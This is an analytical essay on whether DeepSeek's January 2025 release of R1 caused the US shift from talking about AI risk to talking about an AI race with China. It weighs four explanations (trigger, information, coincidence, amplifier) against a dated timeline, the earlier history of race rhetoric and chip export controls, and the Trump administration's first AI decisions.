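# Did DeepSeek cause the 2025 shift from AI risk to an AI race with China?

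## January 2025 and the four explanations

In the first weeks of 2025, American politicians, technology executives and journalists began to talk about artificial intelligence less as a danger to manage and more as a contest with China. Many people trace the change to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and shook stock markets a week later. Others reply that Donald Trump became president on the day of the release, and that American companies and officials had been talking about a race with China for years. The answer depends on details of that January that later accounts often leave unclear, beginning with what DeepSeek had made.

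### DeepSeek and R1

DeepSeek is a research laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. It builds large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and releases them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, already had a reasoning model called o1. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2025), described o1 as alone on the market until R1 arrived.

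*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. DeepSeek gave the base version of V3 questions in mathematics, coding and logic that had checkable answers, and sampled sixteen answers to each. A simple set of rules scored every answer on whether the result was right and whether the layout followed instructions. Training then adjusted the model to make answers that scored above the average for their group of sixteen more likely. This stage used no examples of good reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the answers grew longer. This early version's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek produced R1 through further rounds of training that included readable worked examples and ordinary conversation.

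On the day of release DeepSeek (2025) advertised performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". The claim was roughly fair. The two companies had published scores on eleven of the same tests, and o1 was ahead on six of them, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the American research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be somewhat better in general use, because a laboratory chooses which of its own scores to publish. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output from o1 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and DeepSeek charged $2.19, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's thin ones, so the price difference is weak evidence of who had the better technology.

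The most widely repeated number was $5.6 million. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is the estimated cost of training V3, the base model, not R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million chip-hours, assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, and arrived at $5.576 million. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a little under two months. The H800 is a weakened chip that Nvidia made to comply with the export controls, the American rules that have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022.

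According to DeepSeek's own report, that sum excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers change one part of a design to see what it does. Epoch AI adds that it excludes salaries and administration. Because it is a rental price, it also doesn't show what it costs to buy and house two thousand chips. Nor does it include R1's own training on top of V3's, which Epoch AI guessed had cost about $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed a figure of $294,000 for that training, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported.

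Most of these qualifications disappeared in the last week of January. A Substack round-up, *DeepSeek unstacked*, attributed the $5.6 million to R1 and set it against a $500 billion American plan for data centres, so it was comparing one successful training run with a construction programme. Others called the figure fake. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla posted on 24 January that DeepSeek was a "ccp state psyop". Epoch AI checked the arithmetic against the model's design and found no sign of under-reporting. It also noted that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients in the open during 2024. The figure is therefore probably accurate, but only for that training run, and anyone could have found this out a month before the markets fell.

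### The order of events

Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* gives the dates of the new government's first moves on AI, and a footnote in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives the title of Trump's own order. Pérez-Urbina's *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of technology leaders' language, includes the speech in the last row of the table.

| Date | Event | Distance from R1's release |
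|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and reports its training cost | nearly four weeks before |
| Monday 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | same day |
| Tuesday 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a $500 billion venture by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank | 1 day after |
| Thursday 23 January | Trump signs his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" | 3 days after |
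| Monday 27 January | US technology shares fall sharply, and Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" | 7 days after |
| Tuesday 11 February | Vice President J. D. Vance tells a summit in Paris that he has come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety | 22 days after |

The DeepSeek shock, a burst of market losses, news and political comment, peaked on 27 January, a week after R1's release. American stock exchanges were closed for a public holiday on the 20th, and investors then traded for four full days with R1 freely available and did not panic. Gruber, writing on the 27th, recalled that R1 had attracted attention the week before but that people began to grasp its full repercussions only "over the weekend". On the Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened Americans into the space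 race. By Monday morning DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of the App Store charts, as Hetzner (2025) noted before the markets opened in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. Meyer (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, thought the Trump administration looked as "blindsided" as the investors.

This week matters because people use "DeepSeek" to mean both the release and the shock. The revocation, Stargate and Trump's order all came on or after the day of the release but before the shock. So the claim that "after DeepSeek, Washington changed course" can be true or false depending on which the writer means, and it usually isn't clear that the writer has noticed the difference.

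### What turned, and where

The race frame describes AI mainly as a contest, above all between the United States and China, that one side must win. The risk frame describes AI mainly as a source of harms to prevent, from misuse by criminals to loss of human control over AI systems. The race turn is the shift in early 2025, when the race frame overtook the risk frame in elite AI debate and US policy language.

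The word "mainly" matters in these definitions because many people hold both views. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has long warned about dangerous AI, responded to R1 by calling for tighter export controls on China. Andreessen had earlier used the language of risk to make the race argument, writing that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance. Counting words will not always classify such people correctly. A better sign of the race frame is how it changes an argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of national security turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". Someone who accepts that framing sees a safety rule as a handicap in the contest instead of weighing it on its merits. Critics writing for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, object that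 a race needs a finish line and that AI competition has none.

Whether the race frame is accurate is a separate question from why it spread. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who says the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He finds that its promoters are almost entirely on the American side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the same view and adds the concern that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

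A shift from AI risk to a race with China could show up among officials, companies, news media and the general public, with different evidence for each. Officials leave orders, speeches and testimony. Companies leave advertisements and lobbying papers. For example, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its response to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The administration published the plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". News media leave articles that researchers can count, and opinion polls record the public's views. The four may not move together. A stock-market fall can put China on every front page without changing any official's mind. Officials' public words may also lag behind their private ones. *Axios* reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior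 advisers spoke in public about ethics and misinformation, but in private about little except beating China. If that is right, part of the apparent change of mind in Washington was a change in what officials would say publicly.

### Three ways to be a cause

Suppose Anna plans a picnic for Saturday and cancels it because it rains. If she would have gone had it stayed dry, the rain is a but-for cause of the cancellation, meaning the cancellation would not have happened without it. Now suppose Anna also wakes up with flu, and either the rain or the flu would have kept her at home. The cancellation is then overdetermined. Neither passes the but-for test, because she would still have cancelled without it, even though the cancellation clearly had a cause. Finally, suppose Anna has felt ill since Wednesday and would have cancelled on Saturday morning whatever the weather, but Thursday's forecast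 of rain makes her cancel two days early and give up on finding another date. The forecast is an amplifier, because it made an outcome that was coming anyway earlier and more lasting.

Each explanation depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Nobody can rerun January 2025 without DeepSeek, so the evidence for the counterfactual has to be indirect. Overdetermination makes the counterfactual harder to interpret. If Trump's election and the DeepSeek shock were each enough to cause the shift to an AI race, the shift would have happened without DeepSeek, but that would not show that DeepSeek had no effect.

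### Four explanations

The trigger explanation holds that the shift would not have happened without DeepSeek, which caused it by alarming Americans, as Sputnik had. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, described how a small satellite that did little but beep made Americans afraid of falling behind, and how that fear led to a crash programme that put men on the moon in 1969. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* used much the same reasoning, saying that R1 seemed to shock investors and chief executives into seeing China as a true competitor. The alarm crossed party lines. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, also spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and gave it as a reason for Congress to invest in AI. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the boldest claim,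 that R1 overturned the belief that leading AI needed vast American-controlled computing power "within a single news cycle".

According to the information explanation, people were mostly learning something new rather than panicking. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had thought the United States was two or three years ahead of China. Epoch AI, comparing V3 with American models, now put DeepSeek about six months behind. Anyone who had believed the larger estimate had good reason to reconsider the competition. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes this view. It concludes that the gap was narrower than people had assumed, but rejects the comparison with Sputnik because Chinese models still ran on American hardware and because AI advances in steps that each side copies from the other. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025), in *A Cold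 War Model for AI*, called R1 a "dangerous inflection point" and proposed a system of deterrence, so for them at least, the news about China made the risks of AI more pressing.

This explanation doesn't show why a narrow gap would lead to a race, since a close rival could as easily be a reason to negotiate. Malik (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment* that the same model from an American university would have won applause without the tumult, and that fear of DeepSeek's Chinese origin was behind the panic. A defender of the explanation can answer that the origin was what made the model news, since people would have learned nothing about China from a cheap model made at an American university. That seems right, but it only explains why people paid attention to R1's origin, not why so many of them already thought of Chinese success as an American defeat.

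The coincidence explanation accounts for the shift without DeepSeek. In this view, the election gave control of policy to people who already saw AI as a race with China, and R1 happened to come out the month they took office. The fullest version is Transformer's history of the race story, which begins with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and describes how American technology companies used the plan to argue against regulation and for defence contracts. It gives R1's release part of a sentence. Scale AI, which sells data and software to AI developers and the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". Transformer places the advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after the inauguration and The Diplomat places it in *The Wall Street Journal* on the day itself, but both dates are before the shock.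 The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the shift from general worries about misuse to specific worries about China to 2021 and 2022. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* traces the framing to securitisation, the process by which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national security.

On the amplifier explanation, most of that history is right, but DeepSeek still played a part. Pérez-Urbina dates the start of the shift among technology leaders to the period after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and lists money, technical progress, Trump's election and competition with China among its sources. Pérez-Urbina writes that R1 and other open models "intensified" that competition. Political scientists call this kind of occurrence a focusing event, a sudden and widely noticed event that advocates use to push proposals they already have. For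 example, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to justify a decision already made when he said it showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", an executive order Trump had revoked a week before the shock.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Timing | Who changed their mind | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Race language jumps after 27 January, from a low level | Many people who had talked mainly of risk | Fades with the alarm, unless budgets or laws fix it in place |
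| Information | Follows the evidence about Chinese models, so experts move from December | People who had thought China far behind | As long as the gap stays narrow |
| Coincidence | Rises before 20 January or with the change of government, with no lasting jump after the shock | Few; different people took office | As long as those people hold power |
| Amplifier | Rises before 20 January, then climbs faster after the shock | Few, but existing advocates speak up more and win more of a hearing | The extra rise partly fades and the older trend carries on |

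For government decisions, timing is nearly the cleanest of these tests, because a shock on 27 January cannot have produced an order signed on the 23rd. Timing is less decisive for language. A jump in race talk in early February would fit the trigger and amplifier explanations about equally well, and only the level of race talk before the jump distinguishes them. The information explanation is easier to refute. V3's results and training cost were public in December, so if well-informed people changed their views only when Nvidia's shares fell, they were responding to the commotion more than to the evidence.

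Evidence about who changed their mind is harder to collect and probably more useful. Andreessen's Sputnik post became the emblem of the shock, but he had warned about Chinese dominance well before it, so he cannot count as a convert. Schmidt revised his estimate of the American lead, as the information explanation predicts, but he already thought the US was competing with China, having chaired a national commission that warned about China's progress in AI in 2021. For the trigger explanation to hold, a fair number of influential people must have gone from speaking mainly of AI's dangers in December 2024 to speaking mainly of beating China by March.

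The race frame in government outlasted the market scare. A year later Siegler, in *DeepSought*, judged the scare "more of a hiccup", and the AI boom that R1 had seemed to threaten continued. The administration was still using the language of winning when it published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The coincidence explanation easily accounts for this, since the same officials were still in their jobs. The trigger explanation can too, if the alarm of January shaped a plan that outlived the alarm. But the 23 January order had asked for that plan four days before the shock, so any such influence would have to show in the plan's contents.

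## How far the race frame had spread before 20 January 2025

Talk of an AI race with China was already mainstream before DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that DeepSeek alone did not cause the shift. American officials and executives had described AI as a contest with China since 2017, and by 2022 the government was acting on that view. It is harder to judge whether the race frame had already overtaken the risk frame, because the government was also holding hearings on AI's harms and writing safety rules.

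### A Chinese plan and its American readers

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. American readers remembered that goal but paid less attention to the plan's numbers, which included a target of 1 trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry, or to its promise of AI laws and ethical standards. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely later converted the target to about $190 billion and compared it with market forecasts. Forecasters in 2024 expected the American market to reach $224 billion by 2030, so China could have met its target without dominating the industry.

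The plan still alarmed people in Washington. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. The space-race comparison was therefore years old when Andreessen posted about Sputnik. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can, cited Putin's remark and the Chinese plan as signs of a growing "arms race" rhetoric. So people who worked on AI risk had noticed the race frame, and disliked it, by May 2018.

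Technology companies were just as quick to use the race frame. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer caught his notes, which said that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". He also warned that requiring consent for facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones, according to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023). By July 2019 the argument was common enough that The Intercept (2019) mocked it by warning of an ever-widening "Dystopia Gap". That December, Pascal and Hwang (2019) rejected the comparison outright in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*.

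### A commission with the race in its brief

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, to advise it. In the commission's *Final Report*, its executive director described its mission as maintaining the American advantage in AI. The commissioners therefore started from the idea of a contest and worked out how to win it. In 2021 they warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose by less, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

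Besides asking for what the large companies wanted, the commission warned that concentrating AI in a few firms threatened American competitiveness. The AI Now Institute thinks later proposals mostly dropped this point. The commission closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued their work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body that wanted the United States to prefer "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI.

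The AI Now Institute concluded in April 2023 that race talk had gone from a "sporadic talking point" to an "institutionalized position". Its best evidence comes from a fight over competition law. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that bills to curb their market power would endanger national security. Twelve former defence officials made a similar case in a letter, and *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the technology companies. The institute is a long-standing critic of these companies, so it was looking for such cases. It also recorded the main counterexample, Biden's July 2021 order on competition, which directly rejected the argument and held that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. At that point the race frame was a familiar lobbying argument, but the White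 House could still reject it.

### Chips

The Biden White House accepted the race frame on chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told a Washington summit held by Eric Schmidt's new organisation that national security depended on several technologies, including advanced computing and AI. He said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals and needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department announced the export controls. The Cairo Review treats the speech as the start of two years of steady measures to deny Chinese firms advanced AI chips and hold back China's own chip industry.

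The department publicly justified the rules by pointing to Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance. Transformer, relying on *WIRED*, adds a less public motive, the fear that the first country to build AGI would gain an irreversible advantage. *WIRED* traced much of the work to a small group of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission. Some of the people behind the government's clearest race policy had come to AI through its dangers, and someone who fears powerful AI may well want fewer governments to be able to build it. This makes the risk and race frames hard to separate in practice.

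In April 2023 Sullivan gave a speech, discussed in AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), that set out the domestic half of the strategy, an industrial policy for technologies the government considered strategic. A government that pays to build up its own industry while cutting off a rival's is competing, whatever it calls its policy. The chip controls were 27 months old when R1 came out.

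### A year of safety

In public, though, Washington spent much of 2023 on the risks of AI. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and the Senate began hearings on how to oversee the technology. In October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. It covered discrimination and jobs, and required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If American officials had thought of AI only as a race, they would have had little reason to sign it with China.

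By then the risk frame was strong enough to attract complaints. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that governments were drafting rules for hypothetical future machines while people suffered from the systems already in use. In October 2023, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* described people motivated by national security as one camp among several, alongside people worried about the far future, people worried about present harms, and people after revenue. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay on China's place in American AI policy, found wide agreement that AI needed guardrails. Many of those who wanted guardrails feared a "race to the bottom", so the idea of a race could also be used to argue for regulation.

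*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how the risk and race frames mixed inside Congress. Rachel Leach studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Twenty-one witnesses testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages of their testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes. Eight of the 21 came directly from technology companies, according to Leach's list, and several of the academics had industry ties.

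Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three beliefs, and that senators took them up. The beliefs were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies, in building it, were doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned them against copying China's state-driven style of regulation. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the values of the Communist Party and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy.

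This is good evidence that the race frame had reached even these hearings, where one would least expect it, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered there. Leach was looking for industry's influence on senators' assumptions, coded the transcripts alone and did not count how often each belief came up. "AI nationalism" is also broader than the race frame, because it includes appeals to innovation and small business that mention no rival. When Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, dismissed the idea of pausing AI development, he compared the industry to a gold rush and complained that it had no law enforcers, but did not mention China in that passage. The hearings were about rules, journalism, election deepfakes and the warnings of former insiders, and senators brought up China as one consideration in a discussion of harm.

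A House hearing put more emphasis on competition with China than on the risks of AI. On 25 July 2023, the Senate subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had both signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The next evening, both parties spoke of a contest with China as they opened *Commanding Heights* (2023), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, said America had won the Cold War partly through its technology and was now letting China take that technology. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, spoke of "must-win technologies", with AI first on his list. William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, called the Chinese Communist Party an "existential threat", a phrase that AI safety researchers use about AI.

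Krishnamoorthi also listed responsible regulation among the American strengths that would help win the contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* dates the belief that staying ahead requires giving up safety rules to 2022. That may be right for lobbyists, but it is too early for the House committee, because Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, spoke of both winning and regulating in that speech a year later.

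### The arguments of 2024

In 2024 opponents of regulation used the China argument against a state bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's venture capital firm paid for a website that urged Californians to write to their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Opponents also said the bill would hurt small companies and open-weight models, so the veto doesn't prove that the China argument worked. Still, the firm thought in the summer of 2024 that fear of China would help change voters' minds, even about a state bill with no obvious connection to foreign policy.

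The most influential version of the race argument that year was "Situational Awareness", an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the main steps of his argument. He found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, progress would speed up so much that a lead of a few months might settle the contest. The leader would then gain weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes his claim that the free world's "very survival" would be at stake. He wanted the United States to spend on the order of a trillion dollars on computing and electricity. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on the spread of the technology and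 agreed safety rules.

The argument fails if the people who build such a system cannot control it, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* identifies the belief that they can as the assumption on which this whole school of thought depends. Aschenbrenner cared about safety, and his plan ends in a safety agreement, but he thought winning had to come first.

He also described China as not yet racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised, and expected it to recognise the importance of AGI later. An American reader in June 2024 could accept the whole essay and still regard the Chinese effort as something that had yet to happen.

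In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body separate from Schmidt's that advises Congress on China, turned the forecast into an official recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) opened its list of 32 recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission wanted the Pentagon to help give the project priority, as MeriTalk reported, but offered no particular plan for funding it. The report also described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That judgement covered emerging technologies in general and did not rank language models. Even so, members of Congress who read the report had seen an official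 body call the contest close two months before R1.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, a defence software company, and later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state. Lovely searched the report the day it came out for evidence of Helberg's claim and found none. He wrote in Obsolete that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. The report also referred to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3", and defined AGI in one sentence as both equal to human ability and surpassing the sharpest human minds. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed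 that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

Lovely objected that the commission had proposed a wartime effort without proof that China was racing, though he did not claim that it wasn't. The commission could fairly reply that the Chinese government may hide such a project and that a public report can't cite secret intelligence, but that reasoning would justify the same recommendation about any country and any technology.

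In a reply that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern passed on reports from Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. Hsu had recently talked to investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing and found little interest in an arms race. The people he spoke to expected to let Americans spend the money and make the discoveries, then catch up a few years later and sell the results more cheaply. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with the lead of a year or so it might gain by reaching AGI first, since its success would push China into the race that American hawks said they feared.

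R1 fits Hsu's account quite well. It was a cheap Chinese version of something an American company had already shown to be possible, except that it took months rather than years. It did not answer Lovely, because a model from a private laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund is no evidence of a government programme to reach AGI. But it was easy to mistake for that evidence, which is probably what made it most useful to people who already believed in the race. Until January they mostly had to predict their rival's effort, and afterwards they could point to a Chinese product on their phones.

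### Biden's last weeks

The Biden administration became more openly competitive towards the end of its term. On 13 January 2025 it published a rule on the "diffusion" of AI, which was meant to keep the most powerful AI in friendly countries. The rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. It also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, which no government had done before. The next day Biden signed an order opening federal land to large AI data centres. Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report safety tests, was still in force.

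On 18 January, two days before R1 came out, *Axios* reported that Biden's advisers talked in private of little except beating China. Its reporters thought the administration had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, and that its public emphasis on ethics and safety had been something of a cover. This account offers a way to reconcile the policies, and R1 cannot have influenced it. However, the officials were speaking anonymously in their last days in office, and may have wanted credit for toughness from a successor who would judge them by it. The chip rules suggest that the claim about their priorities was mostly true, but it is less clear that the safety work was insincere, since people at the White House could want both an American lead and tested models.

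### An American story?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", published in May 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race was largely an American construction. The paper came out four months after the DeepSeek shock, but most of its argument is about claims people were making before then. He distinguishes ordinary competition from a strong version of the story, in which the first country to reach a certain level of AI gains a permanent advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes some of the assumptions he thinks this version depends on, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. He grants that something like this might happen one day, but he denies that the Chinese government was pursuing it, and he traces the belief that China was doing so to American companies, officials and researchers. His larger worry is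 that the story could come true because people act on it.

The case is strong on who was talking about a race, and much of the material above supports it. But the evidence is less independent than it can look. Transformer's history of the race story draws on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the history's author and editor, so the two should not count as separate sources. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* provides some support from elsewhere. It reviewed academic and policy writing and found critics who similarly charged that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

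People who think the competition is real have a good reply, part of which Krishnamoorthi gave in 2023. He quoted China's leader, Xi Jinping, as saying that his country must win the battle for core technologies to avoid being trapped at the bottom of the world economy, so the idea of a technological contest was not an American invention. Gallagher worried about China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the army, which would matter for weapons whether or not anyone ever built AGI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its dangers are real, but thinks key parts of Washington's story need a harder look. In that story, the race has a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage, and the only sensible plan is to move at top speed while denying China as many chips as possible. Graylin warns that a strategy built on an incomplete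 picture could do more harm than the threat itself. A writer for the Lowy Institute also takes the rivalry seriously, describing Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit", but sees no clear end to the pursuit.

These positions are closer than the word "fiction" suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is strong for the race to AGI, since the 2024 commission had every reason to present evidence of that race and presented none. The claim is weaker if it extends to commercial and military rivalry, where Beijing had announced its ambitions. The dispute matters less than it might seem to whether DeepSeek caused the shift, because American advocates had been talking about a race, real or invented, for more than seven years before R1.

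### Dominant or second

The race frame had dominated chip policy since October 2022. It was still secondary in rules for AI companies at home, because on 19 January 2025 the federal government did not treat safety rules as a handicap in the race. Biden's order was in force, the government had created an institute to test advanced models for safety, and Congress had not taken up the recommendation for an AGI Manhattan Project. Lobbyists had argued since at least 2018 that safety rules were a handicap, but they had not yet persuaded the White House.

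Americans already thought of AI as a race before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 explains less of the 2025 shift than the usual story supposes. The race frame was too common by then for R1 to have triggered it. The change in early 2025 was that the federal government began to use the race as a reason to remove its own safety rules, and Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign, when few voters had heard of DeepSeek, to repeal Biden's AI order.

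## The order of the US government's decisions

Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Joe Biden's AI order, thirteen months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek did not give him the idea. The new government's AI decisions in its first week also came before the DeepSeek shock of 27 January, so the shock did not cause them. Timing is much less useful for judging later decisions, and the evidence on those is more mixed.

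### What Trump had promised

Lovelace (2024) reported in *The Washington Times* just after the election that Trump had promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel Biden's order on his first day in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". In July 2024 the Republican Party put the repeal in its platform. The party said the order was dangerous, hindered innovation and spread "Radical Leftwing ideas", and offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

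China does not appear in either promise. Trump and his party argued that the order burdened companies and let the government push its politics into AI systems. They were attacking the risk frame by treating safety rules as a cover for censorship, but they weren't arguing that the US was in a race. This complicates the coincidence explanation, because although people who already saw AI as a race did take over the government, the repeal began as a promise about speech and regulation.

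The framing of AI as a race is easier to find among Trump's allies. In March 2024 Senator Ted Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm wrote that Biden's "aggressive regulation" could cause America to lose its global leadership in AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In July, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order with a section titled "Make America First in AI". The drafters wanted a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries.

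Staff at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by officials from Trump's first term, had worked on the draft. The institute said it was not an official position, and Trump's campaign referred the newspaper to an old statement that only Trump and his authorised staff spoke for him. The draft is therefore good evidence of what people around Trump wanted, but weaker evidence of what he had agreed to. In January Trump ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's order but left out the Manhattan Projects.

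Trump had connected AI with China by then. On *All-In*, a podcast that the investor David Sacks co-hosts, he said Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him that AI would need more energy for the US to compete with China. Sacks also held a fundraiser for Trump, who later made him his AI adviser. Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice as science adviser, came from Scale AI, which had told the new president in a newspaper advertisement to win the "AI War".

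In November 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came close to predicting the new administration's first week. He told Lovelace that he fully expected Trump to repeal and replace Biden's order, and that he expected the administration to focus even more on using AI as an advantage over China. He was less sure how it would view open-source AI, and his uncertainty helps in judging what changed later.

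### The first four days

On 20 January Trump revoked Biden's AI order, ending compulsory safety-test reports. The revocation was one item in a long list. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal law on AI, places it at section 2(ggg) of a broader order. The official index to Trump's *Remarks at a Document Signing Ceremony and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025) from that day does not list AI as a subject.

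The Washington Times (2025) covered the revocation and R1 in the same article the day after the revocation. It quoted Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who was pleased to see the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked to put in place. ("Decels" are people who want to slow AI down.) The article also noted that DeepSeek had released its model as Trump took office, and that supporters who feared Chinese dominance liked what he had done. So a journalist was already connecting R1 to the revocation six days before the shock, although Trump had decided to revoke the order long before.

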